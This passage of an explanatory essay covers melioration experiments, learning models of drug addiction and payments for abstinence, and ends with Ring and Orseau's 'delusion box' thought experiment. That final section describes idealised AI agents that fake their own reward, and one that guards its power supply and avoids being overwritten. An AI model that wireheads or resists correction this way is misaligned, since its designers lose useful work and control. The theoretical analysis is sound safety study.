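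He asked people informally, and the example leaves out the opponent's strategy. In game theory, the two shots also win equally often against an opponent who chooses optimally which one to expect. People may therefore have given a sensible answer to a more realistic question.

Pigeons show the same tendency with real food. Herrnstein describes an experiment in which a pigeon could choose between two sources that each released food at irregular intervals. The timer for the first source ran only while the pigeon was working on it. The timer for the second ran all the time, and any food that came due waited until the pigeon collected it. The best policy was to work mostly on the first and visit the second occasionally.

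Two pigeons happened to start close to that policy because of the conditions they had experienced before. Over several weeks they moved towards the second source, which gave more food for each minute spent on it, and their total food fell by more than a third. They would have got more by choosing at random. Failure to find a good policy doesn't explain this, because they started close to one and left it. Hill-climbing doesn't explain it either, because their total food fell almost steadily as their behaviour changed.

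People do not always ignore later effects, and many of them diet or save. Herrnstein and colleagues therefore add a number, μ (mu), for the weight a person gives to what a choice does to later rewards. They call this later effect an *internality*, by analogy with the economist's externality, a cost that falls on somebody else. The value of a choice is then

benefit now + μ × effect on later benefits

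A person meliorates when μ is 0 and maximises when μ is 1. In the two-key experiment, a press of key 1 is worth 2 − 4μ seconds. Anyone whose μ is below one half should press key 1 every time, so the experiment can't distinguish someone who ignores the future from someone who gives it 40 per cent of its proper weight.

### When people do better

Herrnstein and colleagues ran five experiments to investigate what raises or lowers μ. People used a "money machine" on a computer screen, where pressing an arrow key made a coin drop from one of two hoppers. They earned about $10 in a session, and in a typical experiment a consistent maximiser would have earned about 50 per cent more than a consistent meliorator.

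In some experiments, people's recent choices changed the value of the coins. In others, every coin was worth one cent, but recent choices changed how long each coin took to fall. The researchers also varied how many recent choices counted. The index in the table is 0 when people choose in the best proportions and 1 when they choose in the proportions that melioration predicts.

| Experiment | What recent choices altered | Number of choices that counted | Melioration index |
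|---|---|---|---|
| First | Value of the coins | 6 | 0.17 |
| First | Value of the coins | 20 | 0.31 |
| Second, first session | Value, with one coin rising as the other fell | 6 | 0.47 |
| Second, first session | Value, with one coin rising as the other fell | 20 | 0.73 |
| Third, constant gap between coins | Value of the coins | 10 | 0.31 |
| Third, constant gap between coins | Time to fall | 10 | 0.78 |
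| Fourth, earning coins | Time to fall | 3 | 0.46 |
| Fourth, earning coins | Time to fall | 10 | 0.85 |

People were more prone to melioration when rewards depended on a longer history of choices. When twenty choices count, each one changes later rewards only slightly, so the effect is harder to notice even though it lasts longer. In the second experiment, this difference disappeared when people did a second session. People also did much better when the coins changed in value than when they changed in speed, perhaps because the screen showed the value as a number but people had to judge the time themselves. In another part of the third experiment, where the better-paying option changed with the mixture of choices, people chose each hopper about half the time, which may mean they were choosing nearly at random.

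The fourth experiment separated melioration from impatience. In one session each coin added a cent to a person's earnings, and in the other it took a cent away, so people should have wanted the coins to fall as slowly as possible. Someone impatient to see a coin land would choose the fast one in both sessions. When coins took money away, the fast coin was the right choice, because choosing slow coins made all later coins fall faster. A meliorator would choose the slow coin to put off the loss.

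With a history of ten choices, people chose the option that was worse in the long run about 85 per cent of the time when earning coins and about 74 per cent of the time when losing them. Over the whole experiment, the difference between earning and losing fell just short of statistical significance. Impatience may have contributed a little, but most people picked whichever coin was better at that moment, whether it was the fast one or the slow one.

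In the last experiment, three groups of twelve people played the version with falling times. The first group got no hint. The second was told that repeatedly choosing one side might speed up or slow down both sides. The third was told which side would speed up both if chosen repeatedly, and which would slow both down. Towards the end of the session, people chose the currently faster side 86 per cent of the time with no hint, 73 per cent with the weak hint and 40 per cent with the strong one.

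Information clearly helped, but only three of the twelve people with the strong hint came close to maximising, and two still meliorated. Some people who ignored the hint said they did not fully believe it, or that the waits they experienced made them doubt it. Others described a reasonable rule after the session but had made the wrong choice more than a quarter of the time. The group with the weak hint chose the faster side 58 per cent of the time in the first two thirds of the session and 73 per cent in the last third. Like the pigeons, this group moved away from a better policy with experience.

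The strong hint gave the direction of the effect but not its size, so a person couldn't tell from the hint alone whether the later speed-up was worth an extra two seconds now. To find out, they would have had to choose the slower side many times in a row.

### Could anyone have learned the rule?

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) argue in *Melioration as Rational Choice* that this is too much to expect. They used a version known as the Harvard game, in which each choice pays either two cents or nothing. Let n be how many of a person's last ten choices were the option that is better in the long run. That option pays with probability n/15, and the other with probability n/15 + 1/3. Someone who always picks the better option therefore wins two thirds of the time, while someone who always picks the other wins one third of the time.

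Twelve students made 800 choices each. Seven favoured the option that was better at the moment, three favoured the one that was better in the long run, and two showed no clear preference. The students earned $7.72 on average. Always choosing the option that was better in the long run would have earned them about $10.67, and always choosing the one that was better at the moment would have earned them $5.33.

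Sims and colleagues then asked what an ideal learner could have known. They wrote a Bayesian program, which compares many possible rules and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The program was not told how many past choices mattered. It also had to infer that only the number of choices of each kind counts, which reduces the 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices to 11 situations. It then had to estimate the chance of winning in each situation from a series of wins and losses.

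When the program was given each student's first 400 choices and their results, it rated the best option as the worst for about half of the students. Copies of the program that made their own choices also came to favour melioration. If the program chose at random, it needed more than 20,000 trials to identify the better option in the long run. A person would need almost 24 hours to complete that many. Picking the better option three times out of four did not help, because the other option then paid almost every time it was chosen and so looked even more attractive.

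Choosing in runs worked much better. A program that repeated its last choice three times out of four learned the rule in roughly the number of trials the students had. A learner finds out what constant maximising earns only after ten good choices in a row. Any given ten choices will all be good about once in 1,000 times if the program chooses at random, but about once in 27 times if it repeats itself this often. The learner in this game therefore has to stay with an option until its later effects appear, and exploring more often is not enough.

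This could also change how we interpret an earlier finding that impulsive people are more likely to meliorate. They may care about the final total as much as anyone but switch too often to discover how to raise it.

The objection is strong against the claim that melioration proves people irrational, but it does less to explain the original experiment, where every choice paid and chance played no part. Anyone who pressed key 2 a dozen times in a row would have seen the wait fall from 8 seconds to 4, so the figure of 20,000 trials doesn't apply there. Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A Re-examination of Melioration and Rational Choice*, do find that chance matters. People maximised when the payoffs varied in size and meliorated when they varied in probability, although practice without rewards could overcome this. But the 1993 experiments with falling times also had no element of chance, and they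 produced some of the strongest melioration.

Other attempts to inform people have had mixed results. According to Sims and colleagues, people do better when a cue shows their current situation, such as how many times they recently chose each option. Gureckis and Love (2009) studied such cues in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray gave participants explicit feedback about the best possible earnings, but the participants still settled on a poor strategy.

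*You don't want to know what you're missing* (Otto and Love, 2010) found that people did much worse when they could see what the other option would have paid. An ideal learner could ignore that information or use it to work out the rule. But someone who compares current payoffs would see, after every choice that was good in the long run, that the other option would have paid more right away.

Even when Sims and colleagues told their program that the rewards depended on the number of recent choices of each kind, it needed several thousand trials to learn them accurately. They concede that people might do better, because people tend to expect simple, straight-line relationships, and this game has one. Herrnstein had already answered the complaint that his tasks were too complex by saying that few decisions in ordinary life are simpler. That is a good reason to take the results seriously outside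 the laboratory, but it doesn't settle whether people undervalue later rewards or fail to learn about them.

### Delayed feedback in plain view

Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) designed a more transparent task for *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*. People learned the values of six colours or patterns by choosing between two at a time. Each was worth a fixed total of between 8 and 18 points, plus a little random variation, regardless of earlier choices. The screen showed some of the points right after the choice and the rest after the next choice, alongside the item that had earned them.

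All the points counted equally towards a payment at the end of the study. To value an item correctly, people only had to add its two parts. Seeing some points earlier did not bring any money sooner.

People still gave the immediate points more weight, 2.4 times as much as the delayed points in the first study and 1.4 times as much in the second. Suppose one item gives 8 points at once and 4 later, and another gives 5 at once and 9 later. The second is worth more in total, 14 points to 12. But if a person gives the immediate points a weight of 2.4, the first item scores 23.2 and the second 21, so they would choose the worse item. With a weight of 1.4, the scores are 15.2 and 16, so they would choose the better one.

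The table shows how often people chose the better item, depending on whether it was the one that gave more of its points immediately or the one that gave more of them later.

| Study | People analysed | Better item gave more at once | Better item gave more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 87 | 88 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Patterns | 90 | 77 per cent | 62 per cent |

These figures leave out the first 21 of the 105 choices, when people knew little about the items. They also leave out people who did badly even when the timing of the points could not mislead them, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. With practice, people gave more weight to both kinds of points, but the increase was larger for immediate points.

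Cotet and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias toward immediate points. People might learn more from these points because they feel more like the result of their own action, so the team had 57 people watch another person make 63 choices before they chose for themselves. These participants still gave the immediate points about 1.8 times as much weight. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the immediate points only slightly longer, and those who looked longer did not consistently show a stronger bias.

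Memory tests suggest that much of the problem lies in learning. In a later study, people's estimates of an item's immediate points were off by 2.0 on average, and their estimates of its delayed points were off by 2.7. When people ranked the items by total value, their rankings followed the immediate points more closely than the delayed ones. Someone who knew the true totals but preferred early good news should still have ranked the items correctly.

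A model that learns faster from immediate than from delayed points reproduces much of this behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the bias kept growing with practice. The bias was not universal. Across four studies, a model that treated the two kinds of points alike was the best fit for a third of the people. The link to ordinary impatience is weak. In the first study, people with a stronger bias were more likely to prefer money today over a larger sum in a month, but the team did not find this when they repeated the test in another study.

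This task answers the complaint that melioration appears only when the rule is almost impossible to discover. It doesn't show that the same bias explains everything people did with the two keys, where the later effects were spread over ten choices and nothing on the screen connected them to their cause. For a rough comparison, weights of 2.4 and 1.4 on immediate points mean that delayed points counted for about 0.4 and 0.7 of their proper value. If people had applied the same weights to the two keys, a μ of 0.4 would have led them to press key 1 every time and earn $2, while a μ of 0.7 would have led them to choose key 2 and earn $3.

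## Drug addiction: false prediction errors, withdrawal and relief

In the experiment with two keys, the effect of a press on later waits was gone after ten more presses, whereas a drug can affect its user for weeks or years. Many people go on taking a drug after concluding that it does them more harm than good. Theories of learning offer two main explanations. In one, the drug corrupts the reward predictor, so the user expects more from the next dose than it will bring. In the other, the user may predict everything correctly, but stopping makes life worse before it makes it better, so someone who looks only a little way ahead keeps taking the drug.

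### An error that never reaches zero

When a reward arrives exactly as predicted, the prediction error is zero and learning stops. Cocaine may prevent this, because it raises dopamine chemically, however well the user saw the dose coming. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model on that idea. Apart from a detail of the discounting, his prediction error is

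δ = max( r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D )

D is the dopamine that the drug produces, and V is the predicted value of the situation that leads to the reward. The formula adds D to the ordinary prediction error and keeps the total from falling below D. In the table, food and a drug each bring a reward of 16, nothing follows either, α is one half and D is 2.

| Time received | Error, food | V, food | Error, drug | V, drug |
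|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| 2nd | 8 | 12 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 14 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| 4th | 2 | 15 | 2.3 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 1 | 15.5 | 2 | 17.9 |
| 6th | 0.5 | 15.8 | 2 | 18.9 |
| 28th | 0 | 16 | 2 | 40.9 |
| 100th | 0 | 16 | 2 | 112.9 |

The lower limit on the error causes most of the harm. Without it, V for the drug would settle at 18, and the drug would be like slightly better food. With the limit, V eventually rises by 1 with every dose. From the 28th dose on, the learner values the drug above an ordinary reward of 40, although no dose has ever brought more than 16 (or 18, if D counts as reward). The learner ends up worse off by its own measure, though not because it is short-sighted, and more experience makes the problem worse because each dose adds to the overestimate.

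In Redish's own simulations, D was only a fortieth of the drug's ordinary reward. The simulated users still chose the drug less often when the alternative was larger, but the more experience they had, the larger the alternative had to be to have the same effect. They also took less of the drug when its price rose, though their use fell only about half as steeply as it did for an ordinary reward.

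Redish thought it highly unlikely that predicted values really grow without limit. When he let the effect of dopamine weaken by 1 per cent with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated users behaved much as before.

The formula also implies that an experienced user should have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue for the drug and another at the drug itself. Phillips and colleagues had already recorded both in rats trained with cocaine. But the match is looser than it first appeared, because Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reports that later recordings found the two bursts in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, whereas his model has a single signal.

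### Does a fully predicted drug still teach?

A sharper test uses blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue for food when the food is already expected. If a drug always causes a prediction error of at least D, a rat should learn about a new cue for the drug even when it already fully expects the drug.

In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) found that a cue already paired with cocaine blocked learning about a second cue presented with it, just as happens with food.

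Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine that neurons have already released, and can reduce their firing. Nicotine increases the bursts of firing that are supposed to signal the prediction error. The team gave rats either food or infusions of nicotine. For ten days, some rats received the reward together with a first cue, a light or a tone, while the others got that cue at times unrelated to the reward. For four more days, all the rats received the reward with a second cue, and the first group still got the first cue too. The rats could then press one lever that turned on the second cue and another that did nothing. A rat with no interest in the second cue would make about 50 per cent of its presses on the lever that turned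 it on.

| Reward | Presses for the second cue when the first cue already predicted the reward | Presses for the second cue when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Nicotine | 57 per cent | 55 per cent |

The food rats showed blocking and the nicotine rats did not. But 55 per cent is not reliably above 50, so the nicotine rats hadn't clearly learned about the second cue even when nothing blocked that learning, which left hardly any learning for blocking to reduce.

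Jaffe and colleagues then picked the seven nicotine rats that had pressed most for the first cue. These rats made 91 per cent of their presses on the working lever for the first cue and 74 per cent for the second. Eight food rats chosen in the same way made 92 and 66 per cent. Only the drop in the food rats was statistically significant. The team took this as support for Redish's model, but a fall of 17 points in seven animals is weak evidence that no blocking took place. In his 2021 review, Redish describes the result as exactly what his model predicted, with normal blocking in most rats and none in a vulnerable minority, but the pattern in the experiment was less clear than that.

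*Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010) reports another test of Redish's model. The researchers trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, because even a small dose produces a positive error. Redish himself said the results did not fit this prediction. The laser experiments with mice are also hard to reconcile with the model, because the dopamine response to the cue did not grow over hundreds of further stimulations.

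Differences between individuals may explain part of the trouble. Most people who try a drug never become dependent on it. *Smoking cessation among people with mental illness* puts the share who do at 32 per cent for tobacco, 23 for heroin, 17 for cocaine and 15 for alcohol. A model in which every dose raises the value of the next must therefore include a reason why most users do not become dependent. They might stop early or have a smaller D. If so, an experiment on average rats is a poor test of the model, and researchers need a way to identify vulnerable rats in advance.

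Cocaine may also corrupt learning in a way the formula doesn't describe. NIDA's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) concerns rats that had earlier given themselves cocaine. When an expected reward failed to arrive, their dopamine neurons did not reduce their firing as they normally would. An unexpected reward produced a weaker and less precisely timed response. Suppose such a learner lowers its predictions with an α of 0.05 instead of 0.5. If a reward of 16 stops coming, the prediction will still be above 12 after five missed rewards, instead of falling to 0.5.

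Anna Konova and colleagues found something similar in people. According to a summary reproduced in Smith's *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, people with cocaine addiction had a weaker prediction-error signal in two regions that handle reward. The difference came from how their brains responded to the reward they received, rather than to the reward they expected. This comparison can't show whether cocaine weakened the signal or whether people with a weak signal are more likely to become addicted.

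### Simulated users

*Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Palod, Baths and colleagues, 2025) keeps the added D but drops the lower limit on the error, so the values stay finite. The program has three levels. The top level chooses a broad course of action, such as getting coffee, and the lower levels break it into smaller and smaller steps. Each lower level learns from the estimate of the level above it and adds D again, so the drug is most overvalued at the bottom level.

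The program could choose food worth 15, or a drug worth 15 followed by a punishment of 10, with D set to 3. It took the drug more often when a lower level was in control. At every level, it also took the drug more often when it discounted the future more steeply, because the punishment came later. When the food arrived one step later than the drug, the lower levels always chose the drug. This could explain how someone can decide while making plans that a drug isn't worth taking, and then take it anyway. Palod and colleagues have not yet compared the effect of discounting in the model with data from drug users.

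A program can also look addicted without any false prediction error. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained programs to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each situation. On an 8-by-8 board, a seed gave 20 points and made the snake one square longer. A "drug" gave 30 points and added four squares in one version, and gave 120 points and added eight in another. Programs trained with either drug scored lower than those for which the drug did nothing, and ate slightly more drugs than seeds.

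Behzadan and colleagues present this as an extension of Redish's model, but their drug is a large reward with a later drawback, and the learning rule lacks Redish's D term. It also isn't clear that the programs chose badly, because the better choice depends on how long a player survives. A perfect player starts with 60 free squares and could earn 1,200 points by filling them with seeds, compared with about 900 with the stronger drug. A clumsy player that dies after three meals earns 60 points from seeds and 360 from drugs.

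The team also derived a condition under which addiction is certain. On this board, the drug's reward would have to be more than 55 times that of a seed, but theirs gave at most six times. They suggest that the programs may have settled at a local optimum, which more exploration could fix. If so, these snakes are more like the hill-climber stuck at 5 than like Redish's users.

### Taking a drug for relief

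The second explanation starts with the body's reaction to a drug. In 1974 Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that a strong pleasure sets off an *opponent process*, an unpleasant reaction that counteracts the pleasure and outlasts it. The reaction grows with repeated use.

Suppose a dose always lifts a person's mood by 10 points. At first the opposing reaction lowers it by only 2, so the person feels 8 points above normal on the drug and 2 below after it wears off. After many doses the reaction has grown to 9, so the person feels 1 point above normal on the drug and 9 below without it. Both states are worse than before, but the difference between them is still 10 points, so a user who compares only those two states has as much reason as ever to take the next dose.

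George Koob and Michel Le Moal added that mood may not fully return to its old level between doses. As this baseline sinks, the user comes to take the drug to feel nearly normal.

Such a change developed in rats that took nicotine. In *Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats*, the animals could give themselves nicotine in 23-hour sessions three times a week. The researchers measured each rat's reward threshold, which is the weakest current the rat would work to receive through an electrode like those Olds used. Stopping the nicotine did not change the threshold during the first four weeks, but in the fifth and seventh weeks it raised the threshold, so the rats needed a stronger current for it to be rewarding.

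In people, *Nicotine and Cardiovascular Health* attributes the anxiety, irritability and depression of withdrawal to a reduced release of dopamine and other chemical messengers when nicotine is absent. *Neuroadaptive Changes Associated with Smoking* notes that smokers often use nicotine to relieve these symptoms. Nicotine from a cigarette reaches the brain within ten seconds, so it is much easier to connect with the relief than with the worse mood it causes the next day.

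Relief from withdrawal can't fully explain addiction. The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes that people can become dependent on cocaine without withdrawal sickness. *Addiction: A Disease of Learning and Memory* points out that the risk of relapse remains very high after withdrawal symptoms have passed, especially when people encounter reminders of the drug. If withdrawal were the main problem, doctors could lock people away until the symptoms passed, then send them home with a warning.

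### Who gets through the bad weeks?

The effect of a temporary dip depends on how a learner weighs the future. Here are some invented figures for a person's well-being.

| Situation | Well-being per day |
|---|---|
| Regular use | 4 |
| First 20 days after stopping | 1 |
| Every later day without the drug | 6 |

Someone who considers only the next day compares 4 from using with 1 from stopping, and keeps using. Someone who looks 30 days ahead compares 120 from using with 80 from stopping, and also keeps using. Over 60 days, using brings 240 and stopping brings 20 + 240 = 260, so someone who looks that far ahead stops.

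A learner that discounts the future by a constant factor γ per day will stop if γ is above about 0.975. Below that, continuing brings the highest return as the learner measures it. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built a theory of "rational addiction" along these lines in 1988. In their theory, the user looks ahead and maximises utility, but gives the later benefits of stopping too little weight to make up for the early misery, so continuing is not a mistake by the user's own standard.

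Many people who use drugs do say they are making a mistake, though, and make plans to stop that they don't carry out. Ainslie (2018), in *The Picoeconomics of Addiction*, explains this by *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward d days away counts for

1/(1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures impatience. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Ainslie gives the example of people who would take $50 now over $100 in three years, but prefer $100 in nine years to $50 in six. The gap is three years in both cases. With a constant γ, nobody would change their preference simply because both dates had moved.

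With k set at 0.02 per day, a day 50 days away counts half as much as today. The table shows the total discounted well-being over the 60 days from the proposed quit date.

| Plan | If the person keeps using | If the person stops | Preferred course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop today | 159 | 153 | Keep using |
| Stop 60 days from now | 87 | 89 | Stop |

This person sincerely prefers to stop in two months. When the day arrives, the first row applies again, and the person puts off stopping. The person's predictions were not wrong, and they have learned nothing new.

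Treating withdrawal can change the result. If a nicotine patch raised the value of each of the first 20 days from 1 to 3, stopping today would total 187 against 159, although someone who looks only one day ahead would still keep using.

The person also has to discover that day 21 is better. Someone who gives up the attempt after five days has experienced only days worth 1, and could reasonably expect later days to be the same. Like the students in the Harvard game, they may have to continue with a good course for some time before its benefits appear.

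Ainslie thinks willpower comes from treating single choices as part of a series. Suppose a drink tonight is worth 6 and a clear head tomorrow is worth 10. With k at 1 per day, the clear head is worth only 5 tonight, so the person drinks. Now suppose the person sees tonight's choice as settling what they will do on ten evenings, starting with tonight. The drinks are then worth 17.6 in total and the clear heads 20.2, so the person doesn't drink. Four evenings are enough to make the clear heads worth more. With a constant γ, bundling would make no difference, because it would multiply both values by the same amount.

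The method is risky because one lapse can destroy the person's belief that the rest of the series will follow. Ainslie describes how people then protect what is left by declaring an exception. For example, someone may decide that they can refuse cigarettes except after meals, which makes it harder to refuse them after meals from then on.

People with addictions tend to discount the future more steeply than others, and Redish cites evidence that steep discounting predicts relapse. It is less clear whether the steep discounting or the addiction comes first. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which former smokers and drinkers discounted less steeply than current ones, while people who had stopped using opioids long ago discounted about as steeply as current users. Former smokers may have become more patient, or patient smokers may have been more likely to quit. In other studies that Redish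 reviews, people who practised imagining specific future events became more patient and used less of their drug, which suggests that at least some of the impatience can change.

### When everything else loses value

In the invented figures, stopping is unpleasant because of withdrawal, but it may also be unpleasant because little else is left to enjoy. Heyman (1996), in *Resolving the contradictions of addiction*, argues that repeated use lowers the future value of both the drug and competing activities. How often someone does something depends on its value relative to the alternatives, so drug use can increase even as its own value falls.

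According to the matching law, an activity's share of a person's choices equals its share of the total value. Suppose an evening with the drug is worth 8 at first and an evening spent some other way is worth 12. The person then uses the drug on 8/20, or 40 per cent, of evenings. Some years later the drug may be worth only 4, but if the person has lost friends, money and a job, other evenings may be worth only 1. Drug use then rises to 4/5, or 80 per cent, of evenings, even though the drug is worth less than before, because the value of other evenings has fallen even further in proportion.

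This is melioration, with the drug in place of key 1. In an experiment by Heyman and Dunn, current and former heavy drug users were more likely to meliorate than other people. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, calls persistent use a local optimum, meaning the best choice for someone who considers only the current values of the options. Abstinence or controlled use is better over a longer period and when other people's needs are taken into account. In his view, family, reputation and plans for the future matter because they lead people to consider the longer period.

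The drug users Redish and Heyman describe would look alike to an observer, because both take more of a drug even though it rewards them less. Redish's users overestimate the drug's value, while Heyman's may judge it correctly and would be right to choose it on any single evening considered alone. A correct account of the drug's effects would help Redish's users, if they could believe it. Heyman's would have to put up with some bad evenings until the alternatives became more rewarding again.

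### How people stop

Most people who become addicted eventually stop. Heyman uses a survey of more than 42,000 American adults, which asked those who had ever been dependent on a drug how long their dependence had lasted. He counts people as recovered if they had gone at least a year without meeting the criteria for dependence.

| Drug | Time until half had recovered | Share of the remainder recovering each year |
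|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 16 per cent |
| Marijuana | 6 years | 11 per cent |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 4 per cent |

The last column follows from the half-lives, because Heyman found that the yearly rate of recovery stayed about the same however long people had been dependent. About 5 per cent of people who had been dependent on cocaine were still dependent well into their forties, and more than 15 per cent of those dependent on alcohol still drank heavily well into their sixties. Only 16 per cent of currently dependent people were in treatment, even counting self-help groups, so most people who recover probably do so without professional help. The reasons they often give for quitting are money, trouble with the law, or wanting the respect of their children and parents.

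These figures rely on people's memories and leave out some people who died or could not be found. Heyman concludes that probably too few people were missing to change the pattern much. He also argues that the older view of addiction as a lifelong condition came from studies of patients in prison hospitals, who were more likely than other users to be unmarried and unemployed, both of which are associated with a lower chance of quitting.

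### Choice or disease

Heyman concludes that addiction is not a brain disease. Drugs change the brain, but most people stop anyway, and a longer history of dependence doesn't seem to lower the chance of stopping. Alcoholism is partly heritable, but so are religious and political beliefs, which are not generally regarded as compulsive.

A constant rate of stopping among those who still use a drug doesn't mean that any one person's chance of stopping stays constant. Growing older may make it easier to stop while continued drug use makes it harder, and the two effects could cancel out across a large group. People who find it easiest to stop also leave the group first, so the makeup of the group changes over time.

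Researchers on the other side appeal mainly to changes in learning. In Scimex's *People with cocaine addictions have weaker brain reward signals*, Konova says that someone who doesn't track reward properly finds it "much harder to disengage from something that's no longer rewarding". The article also describes addiction as "a disorder and not a choice or a moral weakness". Heyman had objected to earlier brain scans on the grounds that a difference between groups doesn't show what caused it, and the same objection can be raised against Konova's comparison of people with and without addiction.

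Experiments on rats can answer that objection. In *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight caused by self-administration*, rats took either cocaine or sugar and then went without for four weeks. They next learned that one cue goes with another, before either had any value. After the second cue had been paired with reward, the researchers tested whether the rats could infer that the first cue also meant reward. Rats that had taken cocaine were worse at this, and a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor restored the ability. So cocaine can cause a lasting fault in learning. The experiment did not test whether the fault makes an animal keep taking cocaine, the link Heyman says is missing.

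Heyman cites experiments in which rats could choose between cocaine and a saccharin solution. Most chose the saccharin, even after taking a great deal of cocaine. In one study the chance that a rat would switch to saccharin was about 85 per cent, regardless of how much cocaine it had taken. Redish points out that rats will press a lever more times for a dose of cocaine than for saccharin when each is available alone, but the same rats prefer saccharin when they can choose between the two. He infers that two decision systems in the brain value cocaine differently, and that the type of test determines which system controls the choice. A minority of rats prefer cocaine in both tests, and these are also the rats that will cross an electrified floor to get it.

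Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, look for a position between the two sides. They accept that people have little direct control over their dopamine system, but deny that this leaves them unable to control how it affects their actions. They compare this to sight, since people can decide how to act on what they see even though they can't decide what to see. On this view, a craving may be involuntary and very strong without making the next dose inevitable. Redish has moved in a similar direction and now regards addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, including false prediction errors, steep discounting, habit and simple mistakes about what a drug will do. He expects the best treatment to depend on the cause.

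### Paying people to abstain

If people keep using a drug because today is better with it than without it, one remedy is to change that comparison by paying them to abstain. In the invented figures, a payment worth more than 3 points a day would be enough even for a person who looks only one day ahead. It would be needed for only 20 days, because abstinence is better than use from then on.

Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested this idea in a trial published in 1994 with 40 adults dependent on cocaine. Everyone received counselling for 24 weeks. During the first 12 weeks, half of them also earned vouchers for goods whenever a urine sample tested negative for cocaine. The first negative sample earned $2.50, each further one in a row earned more, and a positive sample reset the amount to $2.50. The longest period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the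 other group. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed the treatment, compared with 40 per cent in the other group.

The rising scale of payments resembles Ainslie's bundle of choices, because one lapse puts all the later payments at risk. But the clinic enforces the rule, so it doesn't depend on the person's belief in their own resolve.

Larger trials with smokers found that part of the effect lasts. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered half of 878 employees of an American company up to $750 to quit smoking. After 9 or 12 months, 14.7 per cent of those offered money had quit, compared with 5.0 per cent of the rest. Six months later, after payments had ended, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent. For illegal drugs, Meredith Ginley and colleagues combined 23 trials in 2021 and found that people who had received incentives still had about 22 per cent higher odds of abstinence up to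 a year after treatment.

These results are hard to explain if the drug's value has grown without limit, since vouchers worth a few dollars could hardly compete with it. They are compatible with the milder versions of Redish's model. In 2004 he had already suggested that vouchers work because users remain sensitive to alternatives, and that they sometimes fail because this sensitivity declines with use. He therefore expected payments to help most early in addiction.

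The relapses after payment ends also show that the invented figures are too simple. In them, life without the drug is better from day 21, but the dip can last longer than the payments if a person still has no job or sober friends and still passes the place where they used to buy the drug.

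## The delusion box: would an agent that plans choose to wirehead?

A drug user may take the next dose because they predict wrongly, or because they give more weight to the bad weeks after stopping than to the better years that follow. An agent that predicts correctly and plans far ahead could still choose to wirehead. If it cares only about its own reward, it will do whatever brings the most reward, and nothing brings more than direct control of the signal.

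### An agent that sets its own observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) turned this idea into a formal thought experiment. Its agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total of future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it helps show what an agent would do if it never made a planning mistake.

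The *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on the world's response, and the agent observes the output. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that sets the reward to 1, the highest possible value, at every step.

The agent doesn't know at the start that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this after some exploration, and r̄ the average reward it could earn without the box. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of leaving it alone. Using it is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and can't be below 0 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will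 therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that could earn 0.5 on average has to be 67 per cent sure that the box exists, and one that could earn 0.9 has to be 91 per cent sure. Exploration can make the agent as sure as it needs to be, so only an agent that already earns the maximum has no reason to use the box.

Giving the agent a different aim usually doesn't help. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that wants to reach a goal and recognises success from its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the goal is ten steps away in the real world, but four faked observations would look like success, the agent should try the box even if it thinks the box probably doesn't exist, as long as it puts the probability above 1/64. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would use the box to show itself something easy to predict.

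The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, whose goal is to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The box can only return what the agent's own program puts into it, so the agent learns more by observing the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may be the most suitable for a general artificial intelligence, but most people who build an agent want it to do something other than learn.

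In a second version of the thought experiment, the world can overwrite the agent's program, which amounts to killing it. The reward-maximising agent still sets its reward to 1, but it would lose that reward if its program were overwritten. Ring and Orseau argue that it will therefore behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still watch for threats because it needs to fake only the reward, not its other observations. The agent that wants correct predictions has to blind itself to get them, so it can't see danger coming.

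The ideal wirehead would therefore behave unlike the rats that starved when they had two levers for an hour a day. It would eat, maintain its electrode and guard the power supply. Its designers would get no useful work from it, and they couldn't count on it to stay inactive.

### The tile in the maze

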